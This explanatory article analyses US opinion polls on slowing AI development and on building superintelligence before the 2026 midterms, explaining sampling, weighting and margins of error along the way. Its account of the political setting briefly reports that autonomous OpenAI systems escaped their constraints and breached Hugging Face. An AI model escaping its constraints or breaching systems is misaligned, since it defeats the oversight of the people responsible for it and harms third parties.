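# US public opinion on slowing AI and building superintelligence before the 2026 midterms

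## Background: opinion polls, superintelligence and the political setting in autumn 2026

In the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, polls found that most Americans were uneasy about artificial intelligence (AI) and the speed of its development. A Wall Street Journal poll published in September found that most Americans wanted AI development slowed. In a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). A survey published on October 29 by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy research organization, found that more Americans said AI's risks outweigh its benefits than said the reverse.

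### Superintelligence, slowdown, pause and ban

Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Bryson Gillette used this definition and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. "AI" is a much broader term that includes everything from spam filters to chatbots. In late September 2026 the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the term can now also mean AI in general.

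People who want to restrain AI may be asking for different things. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower speed, a pause stops it temporarily, and a ban stops it permanently. Any of these could apply to all advanced AI or only to superintelligence, and a person can support one and reject the others. The company leaders who spoke up in September 2026 wanted a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models but added that "progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI also said that "pacing" AI does not mean stopping it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

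Polls often ask a pace question, which is about how fast AI is developing or should develop. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which run a polling center together, asked whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Someone who answers "too fast" is judging the current speed, and might favor a slowdown, a pause or a ban, or might think that nothing can be done. Opposition to companies building superintelligence is closer to support for a ban, but only on one kind of AI, and people can disapprove of a project without wanting a law against it.

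### How a poll works

A pollster first chooses a population, the group that the results should describe. In national US polls, this is usually adults, registered voters or likely voters. Adults include people who cannot vote or never do. Likely voters are those the pollster expects to vote in the coming election, usually based on their stated plans and past voting. A finding about one group may not hold for another, so a view held by 58% of registered voters is not necessarily held by 58% of Americans.

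For a probability-based sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of home addresses. Many organizations recruit a standing panel this way and survey its members repeatedly. The AP-NORC poll used such a panel, AmeriSpeak, and interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The alternative is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys. It is cheaper and faster, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster cannot see. This is a real concern for polls about AI, because people who sign up for online surveys presumably spend more time online than those who don't.

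A large number of responses does not solve this problem. In September, President Donald Trump asked his followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" as a new name for AI. "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). "Superior intelligence" had won at least one earlier poll of the same followers, according to Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from the end of September in which 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Trump's followers had no option to keep the old name, so his polls and YouGov's differed in their questions as well as in who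 answered.

Pollsters then weight the answers to correct for known imbalances. If young adults make up 10% of a sample but 20% of the population, each young respondent's answer counts twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania weighted its early-2026 survey on AI to national figures for traits including age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Weighting works only for traits that the pollster has measured. It can make an opt-in panel's age structure match the country's, but it cannot remove a difference in attitudes between volunteers and non-volunteers of the same age, sex and education.

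The Annenberg document is an example of toplines, a poll's published list of questions, answer options and overall percentages. Toplines give the full wording of each question, which news stories often shorten. They also show whether respondents had a don't-know option. A third of Annenberg's respondents chose "not sure" when asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Without that option, many of them would probably have picked a side, and the public would have looked more decided than it was.

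Political polls also often measure net favorability and issue salience. Net favorability is the percentage of people with a favorable view of something minus the percentage with an unfavorable view, so 30% favorable and 50% unfavorable gives −20. Issue salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. For example, a large majority can dislike AI but still choose candidates based on the cost of living because it matters more to them.

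### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample will differ somewhat from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would leave a result 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the fraction of respondents who gave a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much results typically differ from the true figure. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

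In the Bryson Gillette survey, the proportion p is 0.58 and the sample size n is 1,000. The standard error is the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000, or about 0.0156. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. The range is therefore about 55% to 61%, which is entirely above 50%.

That calculation leaves out the effect of weighting. When some answers count more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance affects it more. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of the result divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. The Annenberg survey had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68. Pollsters usually publish the margin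 for an even split, p = 0.5, because it is widest there. The simple formula then gives 2.7 points, and multiplying by the square root of 1.68, about 1.30, gives the 3.5 points that the Annenberg Public Policy Center published. The weighted survey was as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 people.

With the same design effect, the Bryson Gillette margin would widen from 3.1 to about 4 points, and the lower end of the range would still be 54%. The design effect would have to be nearly 7 for the lower end to fall to 50%. The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 respondents also has a larger published margin than the simple formula gives, 2.9 points instead of 2.1, which implies a design effect of about 1.9.

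Margins of error are much wider for subgroups. Annenberg's sample included only 115 independents, which gives a margin of about 9 points before weighting and perhaps 12 after. The margin on the gap between two answers is also wider than the margin on either one, up to about twice as wide when nearly everyone chose one of the two. A 4-point lead in a poll with a 3-point margin may therefore be due to chance.

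The margin of error covers only errors due to chance. A leading question, or a sample that misses a certain kind of person, can move a result by more than 3 points without changing the published margin. The formula also assumes random selection, so the 0.4-point margin it would give for Trump's 50,000 votes is meaningless as a statement about the American public.

### The political setting

AP-NORC and Bryson Gillette both conducted their polls in late September 2026, after several weeks of prominent news coverage of AI's risks. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same month, autonomous systems built by OpenAI escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New Indian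 Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) described this as the first in a series of such incidents and said that voters were pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI. An Anthropic researcher then resigned, warning of the threat to humanity.

Amodei's essay followed in the second week of September. Amodei argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The risks Amodei listed were loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The first proposal, which companies could adopt at once, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree, with government help, on common safety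 standards and limits to the rate of progress. The plan included a request for an antitrust waiver, because coordination between competitors can violate antitrust law.

The international part of the plan was more ambitious. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the US and its adversaries could most feasibly agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be the hardest. The plan for a slowdown therefore included a ban on certain uses of AI, but not on building it.

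Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call for a slowdown, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown. Still, poll respondents in late September who wanted AI slowed were agreeing with several of the people building it.

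Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland on September 13 that the US was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, Stanciuc reported. On September 22 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the US rejected international control of AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. Walker noted that Trump took this position despite advisers' warnings that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms.

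A week later, on September 29, Trump had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Afterwards he told reporters that the group believed in "tremendous self-regulation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). The guests had also discussed local opposition to data centers, the computing facilities that AI depends on. Data centers had by then become an issue in major midterm races (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*).

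The same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change under the heading of an "era of super intelligence". Trump complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The order requires federal agencies to use the new name in letters, press statements, websites and reports, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It doesn't change the legal definition, so "super intelligence" means whatever US law already defines as AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, a deadline that fell after the election. Compton noted in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence",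 which was separate from the order.

Lawler described the new name as part of an effort to counter the public backlash against AI and data centers. The name also complicates polling, because people who have picked up the government's usage could think a question about superintelligence refers to today's chatbots. Pollsters can reduce that risk by defining the term in the question.

In mid-September, Congress was divided over AI regulation and major legislation looked unlikely, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Mousicos wrote on October 30, four days before the election, that no federal AI law had passed. Neither the president nor Congress had acted on the wishes of Americans who told pollsters they wanted AI slowed or regulated.

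### Dates and samples of the main polls

Fieldwork dates are the days when a pollster interviewed respondents, which can be well before the results are published. AP-NORC published its results ten days after its last interview, and Annenberg published about seven weeks after its own. Annenberg's interviews ended almost six months before Amodei's essay, so its respondents could not have been reacting to the September debate.

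| Poll | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026 | May 7, 2026 | 1,330 adults | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Wall Street Journal | – | September 2026 | – | The Wall Street Journal |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2,140 adults | AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research |
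| Chicago Council | – | October 29, 2026 | – | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| Bryson Gillette | End of September 2026 | October 30, 2026 (news coverage) | 1,000 registered voters | Bryson Gillette |

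## Polls on how fast AI should develop

Only 28% of respondents in the Wall Street Journal's September 2026 poll wanted AI technology to move full speed ahead, according to the economist Paul Krugman's *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (September 30, 2026). Krugman summarized the remaining answers together, writing that everyone else wanted AI slowed or stopped, temporarily or permanently. He described the respondents as Americans, which could mean all adults or only registered voters.

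"Everyone else" would be 72% of respondents, which is probably too many, because Krugman's summary doesn't account for people who had no opinion or skipped the question, and most polls include some. In two other polls from the first half of 2026, 12% and 16% of respondents gave no opinion on the pace of AI. If the Journal's poll had a similar share, then 56% to 60% of its respondents, still a majority, wanted AI slowed or stopped. That group would fall to half of the sample only if the undecided share reached 22%.

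The summary also combines three demands that would have very different consequences for AI companies. Suppose 7% of respondents were undecided. The other 65% could then consist of 50% for slower development, 10% for a temporary stop and 5% for a permanent one, or of 20%, 25% and 20% respectively. Krugman's sentence fits both cases, but a slowdown alone has close to majority support only in the first.

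### Is AI moving too fast?

Most pollsters ask what people think of the current speed of AI development, not what should be done about it. In an AP-NORC poll conducted from September 24 to 28, 64% of adults answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The published margin of error is 2.9 points, which gives a range of about 61% to 67% for "too fast". The three answers add up to 99%, so respondents either had no "don't know" option or rarely used it.

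In a Fox News poll of registered voters from January 23 to 26, 2026, 6 in 10 said that the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, 3 in 10 said that the pace was about right and 6% said that it was moving too slowly (Fox News, 2026). The question was about the "use" of AI, not its development. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) put the share who thought the pace was right at one in three. Either 32% or 33% would fit both descriptions. Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, directed the poll. They drew 1,005 people at random from a national voter file, interviewed 751 by telephone and texted the other 254 an invitation to answer online.

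The difference between "use" and "development" could matter. Someone may think that employers and schools are adopting chatbots too quickly without having any view on how fast companies should build better models. Still, the two polls gave similar results. To check whether a gap between two independent polls could be due to chance, one combines their margins of error:

margin on the difference = √( m₁² + m₂² )

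Here m₁ and m₂ are the two polls' margins of error, 3 points for Fox News and 2.9 for AP-NORC. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 4.2 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap between 60% and 64%.

Two other pollsters asked whether AI is "advancing" too quickly, and both made more allowance for people without an opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. Pew interviewed 5,119 adults in its standing panel from February 17 to 23. In a poll for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 65% said too quickly, 22% said about the right pace and 1% said too slowly. The remaining 12% gave none of these answers.

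The "too fast" share is 60% to 65% in all four polls, whether or not many respondents are undecided. The other answers vary more. "About right" gets 27% from AP-NORC and about 30% from Fox News, but only 19% from Pew and 22% from YouGov. "Too slow" gets 6% or 8% in the first two polls and 1% or 2% in the other two. One plausible explanation is that many people with no real opinion pick the middle answer when a poll doesn't let them say they are unsure, while people who think AI is moving too fast say so either way. The polls also differ in other respects, so this is only a guess. If it is correct, the share of adults actually satisfied with the pace is closer to a fifth than to a third.

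One September poll had a clearly lower result, with half of voters saying that AI was moving too fast, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on September 16. Pollsters interviewed 1,502 registered voters in the first half of the month. The sponsor was a new organization that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in New York, during which he became a top target of the AI industry. The poll also found that voters of both parties want the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI.

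The 14-point gap between this poll and AP-NORC's probably comes from the wording of the question, the answer options or the way the pollster recruited respondents. Chance cannot explain it. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.5 points for 1,502 respondents, and even if weighting raised that to 3.5, the margin on the difference would be only about 4.5 points. The sponsor's interests don't explain the gap either, because an organization that wants more public control over AI would presumably prefer a high number. Sampling registered voters doesn't explain it, since Fox News did the same and got 60%. A don't-know option also seems an unlikely cause, because Pew and YouGov still found more than 60% when many respondents were undecided.

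| Pollster or sponsor | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26, 2026 | By February 3, 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | 2026 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist and YouGov | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 2026 | Adults | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
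| Alex Bores's organization | September 2026 | September 16, 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Half | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Older people are more likely to say that AI is advancing too fast. In the Economist poll, 28% of adults under 45 said that AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more worried about the pace than those under 30, and that women were more worried than men. In another YouGov survey from May 2026, 79% of people aged 65 and older said that AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Among all respondents, 71% said so, 6 points more than in the Economist poll, which YouGov conducted at about the same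 time.

The pace question groups together people who can mean quite different things when they say that AI is moving too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate. Slowing the training of the most advanced models, as several company leaders proposed in September, might do little to prevent those losses. Someone who fears losing control of AI would care much more about those models than about trucks.

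In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This does not necessarily mean they thought it was developing too fast, since someone enthusiastic about AI could give the same answer.

### Should companies slow down?

Some pollsters ask directly what should happen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), dated September 18, reports that most Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped. This is closer to a policy preference than saying AI is developing "too fast", which doesn't distinguish a slowdown from a stop. CBS News also found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. People with both views have a reason to prefer a slowdown, because a permanent stop would also give up the advances they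 hope for.

An earlier poll, the 2025 Axios Harris 100, stated the drawback of each choice. Axios' *Americans to business* (May 2025) reported that 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that leads to mistakes. The preference for slow development was consistent across generations, though younger adults are somewhat more likely to be satisfied with the current pace.

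The 77% is higher than any of the "too fast" results in the table. One reason is that the two answers add up to 100%, with no middle group, so people who thought the current pace was about right had to choose between slow and quick. If opinion in May 2025 resembled what AP-NORC found in September 2026, about half of this middle group chose "slowly", since 64% plus half of 27% is about 77%. The wording probably raised the figure too, because almost everyone would like a company to get things right the first time, including people who don't think AI is moving too fast today.

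*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is an even weaker word than "slow", because a company can be careful and still move quickly. Neither this result nor the Axios one shows that four-fifths of Americans want AI to develop more slowly than it does now.

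The Journal's poll may have had a similar effect on people in the middle. Krugman's summary mentions no option for keeping the current pace. In the AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults said that the pace was about right or too slow, but only 28% of the Journal's respondents wanted full speed ahead. If the two samples held similar views, some people who were content with the pace chose a slowdown or were undecided because they did not want to endorse "full speed". The gap is only 7 points, so differences between the samples could also explain it.

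People who prefer slower development may also disagree about who should bring it about. The Axios question was about how companies should behave, so a respondent could choose "slowly" and still oppose any new law. A company that slows down alone may also fall behind its competitors, which is why Amodei's proposal included an agreement between companies. None of these questions covered whether respondents would want one company to slow down if the others, or China, did not.

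### How many want a pause or a ban?

Support for a pause is harder to measure because pollsters and journalists often combine it with support for a slowdown. In *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (August 2026), Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies can win the public's trust, found that 72% of Americans favored "pausing or slowing" AI development to allow a more careful evaluation of every new model. Strong supporters made up 36% of respondents. The next sentence of the document describes everyone in the 72% as supporting "a pause". But people who wanted only a slowdown could also have agreed with the original statement, so the 72% includes supporters of either policy, and support for a pause alone may be much lower.

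The statement also includes a reason to agree, that new models would be evaluated more carefully, but no reason to disagree. Respondents might answer differently if they had to weigh more careful evaluation against delayed medical advances. The Axios question, by contrast, mentioned both delays and mistakes.

Just Capital's 72% only coincidentally matches the share of the Journal's respondents who did not choose full speed ahead. Just Capital's figure counts only people who said they support pausing or slowing. The Journal's 72% is everyone except the 28% who chose full speed ahead, so it includes any undecided respondents and those who want a permanent stop.

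For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online from September 29 to October 5, 2025, with a published margin of error of 2.2 points. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. The poll took place almost a year before Amodei's essay and the incidents of summer 2026, so it doesn't measure support for a pause just before the midterms.

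The two shares add up to well over 100%, so many respondents must have supported both demands. If 73% supported slow development and 64% supported a pause, for example, then at least 73 + 64 − 100 = 37% supported both. This makes sense if people see a pause as a first step, with slower development afterwards. These figures are not directly comparable with those from a poll in which each respondent picks one answer, because someone who would accept either a slowdown or a pause counts as a supporter of both in Bryson Gillette's results, but only of their preferred option in a single-choice poll. Support for a pause will therefore look much smaller in a single-choice poll, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

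The condition "until proven safe" also leaves the length of the pause open. The pause would end only when someone had shown that advanced AI is safe, so if developers could never prove it, the pause would in effect become a ban. Respondents who expected proof within a year and respondents who thought it impossible could both support the statement while asking for very different things.

| Pollster or publisher | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Demand | Support |
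|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris | – | May 27, 2025 | Americans | Companies should develop AI slowly and get it right | 77% |
| Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025 | October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Slow, regulated development | Nearly three-quarters |
| Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025 | October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
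| Just Capital | – | August 2026 | Americans | Pausing or slowing, to evaluate each model release | 72% |
| CBS News | – | September 18, 2026 | Americans | Slow development but don't stop it | Most |
| Wall Street Journal, via Krugman | – | September 2026 | Americans | Slower development, a temporary stop or a permanent stop | At most 72% |

Of these polls, only the Journal's and CBS News's distinguished stopping AI development from slowing it. Krugman's summary gives no separate figure for people who want AI stopped permanently. Since 28% opposed any slowdown in the Journal's poll, that group could be almost any size up to 72%. In the CBS News poll, more than half chose to slow AI without stopping it, so fewer than half can have wanted a stop, assuming each respondent picked one answer. If about the same share opposed any slowdown as in the Journal's poll, at most about 22% could have wanted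 AI stopped. This limit is rough because it combines two different polls. It also counts temporary and permanent stops together, so the share who want a permanent ban on all AI development is probably smaller still.

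## Polls on building superintelligence and losing control of AI

Few Americans seem to want to stop all AI development, but 58% of registered voters in the Bryson Gillette survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the same survey, 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it if companies built it.

### The Bryson Gillette survey

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm that helps clients influence public opinion and government, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. Mousicos reported the results on October 30 and linked to the firm's report, *Powershift*. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, so respondents were judging something that companies hope to build rather than the chatbots they may already use at work.

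The 58% doesn't show how many voters were in favor, because the other 42% includes both supporters and people with no opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll, between 10% and 19% of likely voters answered "not sure" to each of three questions about building more powerful AI. If the undecided share was similar in the Bryson Gillette survey, 23% to 32% of its respondents supported building superintelligence, and opponents outnumbered supporters by roughly two to one.

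The 61% measures what respondents expect, not what they want. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 8 in 10 Americans wanted humans to keep control of AI, according to Fortune. Together, the two results suggest that many people want humans to keep control but expect them to lose it, though AP-NORC asked about AI in general and surveyed adults rather than registered voters.

The percentages are consistent with voters opposing superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it, but don't prove that this is the reason. Since 58% opposed it and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control, at least 19% of respondents (58 + 61 − 100) and at most 58% held both views. So between a third and all of the opponents expected this loss of control. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because people who expect to lose control of a machine have an obvious reason not to want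 it. But voters may also object for other reasons, such as the power that superintelligence would give to whoever owned it.

### Never, or not until it is safe?

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute shows that opponents of superintelligence want different things. Besides the question about an immediate pause, Bryson Gillette asked about "superhuman AI", defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", a slightly higher bar than being smarter than humans at nearly everything.

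Before the questions about benefits and risks, respondents also read background saying that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. They read that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

In Bryson Gillette's poll, 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The firm called these two groups, 64% in total, "not bought in". The 16% who were "bought in" wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Another 16% had ambiguous views.

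The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the same 64%. Nearly half of that group wanted superhuman AI never to exist, though one sentence in the paper could suggest that all of them wanted to wait for proof of safety. The institute also wrote that only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That 5% chose "as quickly as possible". About 11% more accepted normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo.

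Opposition to superhuman AI wasn't simply due to ignorance of its potential benefits. About two-thirds of adults considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and about two-thirds considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about AI's current abilities and found that 72% of those with high scores were not supporters, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But people who described their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert were more common among supporters, so the link between knowledge and support depends on how one measures knowledge.

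Many people who objected to superhuman AI must also have expected it to arrive. Two-thirds of adults thought someone would develop it, and only 23% thought the government or technical limits would prevent it.

In 2026, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence, while in 2025, 64% of adults picked one of two restrictive answers. This doesn't show that opposition fell, because the questions and the groups surveyed were different. Someone who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety is counted in the 64%, but could have answered either way in 2026.

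The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, asked more directly about waiting when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. In that poll, 82% agreed that AI companies should hold off on building smarter-than-human systems "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers.

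This is a much larger majority than Bryson Gillette's 58%, probably because the statement is easier to accept. People who never want superintelligence can agree with it, as can people who look forward to superintelligence but want it to be safe. Respondents also saw no argument against the statement. When the institute presented arguments from both sides on other policies, 59% supported government safety testing and 65% supported formal safety reviews. Comparing different policies is imprecise, but these results suggest that the 82% might shrink if respondents also read about the downsides of waiting.

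An even higher share of likely voters in the same poll, 84%, agreed with a two-sentence statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Respondents who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to address it anyway would probably have agreed too. The 84% is therefore better evidence of support for action by Congress than of how many people expect to lose control of AI. Bryson Gillette's 61% is closer to a measure of that expectation.

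### How many people fear extinction?

A Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30, 2026, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

People can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely, as a parent might be about a child having a car accident. The words "could potentially threaten" also describe only a possible danger, not a prediction that AI will kill everyone.

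A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on September 16, found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that 17% were "almost certain" of this, while 22% considered the risk very small or nonexistent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day as Politico's results and is probably about the same poll, in which case the exact figure for "about two-thirds" is 63%.

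Both headlines describe these answers as fear or terror, but a "moderate chance" is a judgment of probability. The phrase is also vague, since one respondent might use it for a 5% risk and another for a 40% risk.

Far fewer people think that extinction is likely. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll ran from May 29 to June 3, before the summer's incidents and warnings, so the share may have been higher by September. But most of the difference between 73% and 27% probably comes from what the pollsters asked. Politico's results fell from about two-thirds to 17% as the claim became stronger, even though the same people were answering at the same time.

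Even people who call extinction likely may not think about it much. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% thought it was likely and ranked AI that high. Some of the 25% may believe that politicians can't do anything about it. Others may never have considered the question before.

In Politico's poll, about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough that development should pause, according to Landymore. At least 15% of adults therefore saw that chance but did not choose a pause. Among Donald Trump's voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% favored a pause, compared with 70% and 58% of Kamala Harris's voters. The poll also found that 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were warning about extinction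 as a marketing stunt.

Support for a pause was lower when people could also choose a slowdown. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what US companies should do, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down.

### Misuse by humans or harm by AI itself?

People who worry about human survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI, such as terrorists using it to design a biological weapon, rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which possibility concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which act without step-by-step human direction. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

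Of the 73% who were concerned about human survival, at most 33 points can have been more concerned about autonomous agents than about misuse. The other 40 points or more, over half of the group, were more concerned about misuse, had no opinion, or expected no harm, so the 73% is not the share of Americans who mainly fear losing control of AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". Quinnipiac's question shows that more people put misuse first, but it doesn't measure how much more each person worries about misuse than about rogue AI, so it doesn't quite support "much more". A respondent who was terrified of both but slightly more worried about misuse counts the same as one who found the idea of rogue AI ridiculous.

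The two worries can also lead to different policies. Criminals can misuse AI that is far from superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave much of that danger in place. Someone worried about misuse might care more about security checks or who gets access to existing models. But fear of misuse can also be a reason to oppose building superintelligence, because one that its owners controlled perfectly could be the most dangerous tool of all.

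| Pollster | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | What the answer expresses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 2,000 adults | Never develop superhuman AI, or wait until it is safe | 64% |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Wait until companies can show control | 82% |
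| Politico | September 2026 | September 16, 2026 | More than 2,000 adults | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac | – | September 30, 2026 | Adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac | – | September 30, 2026 | Adults | More concern about misuse by humans than about autonomous AI | 52% |
| Bryson Gillette | End of September 2026 | October 30, 2026 (news coverage) | 1,000 registered voters | Opposition to companies building superintelligence | 58% |
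| Bryson Gillette | End of September 2026 | October 30, 2026 (news coverage) | 1,000 registered voters | Humans would keep little or no control | 61% |

### Do opponents of superintelligence want a legal ban?

A voter can oppose companies building superintelligence without wanting the government to forbid it. Some may distrust the government more than the companies, or believe that a US ban would let China build it first. Others may object only to companies being in charge. Adults in the 2025 survey most often chose international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth.

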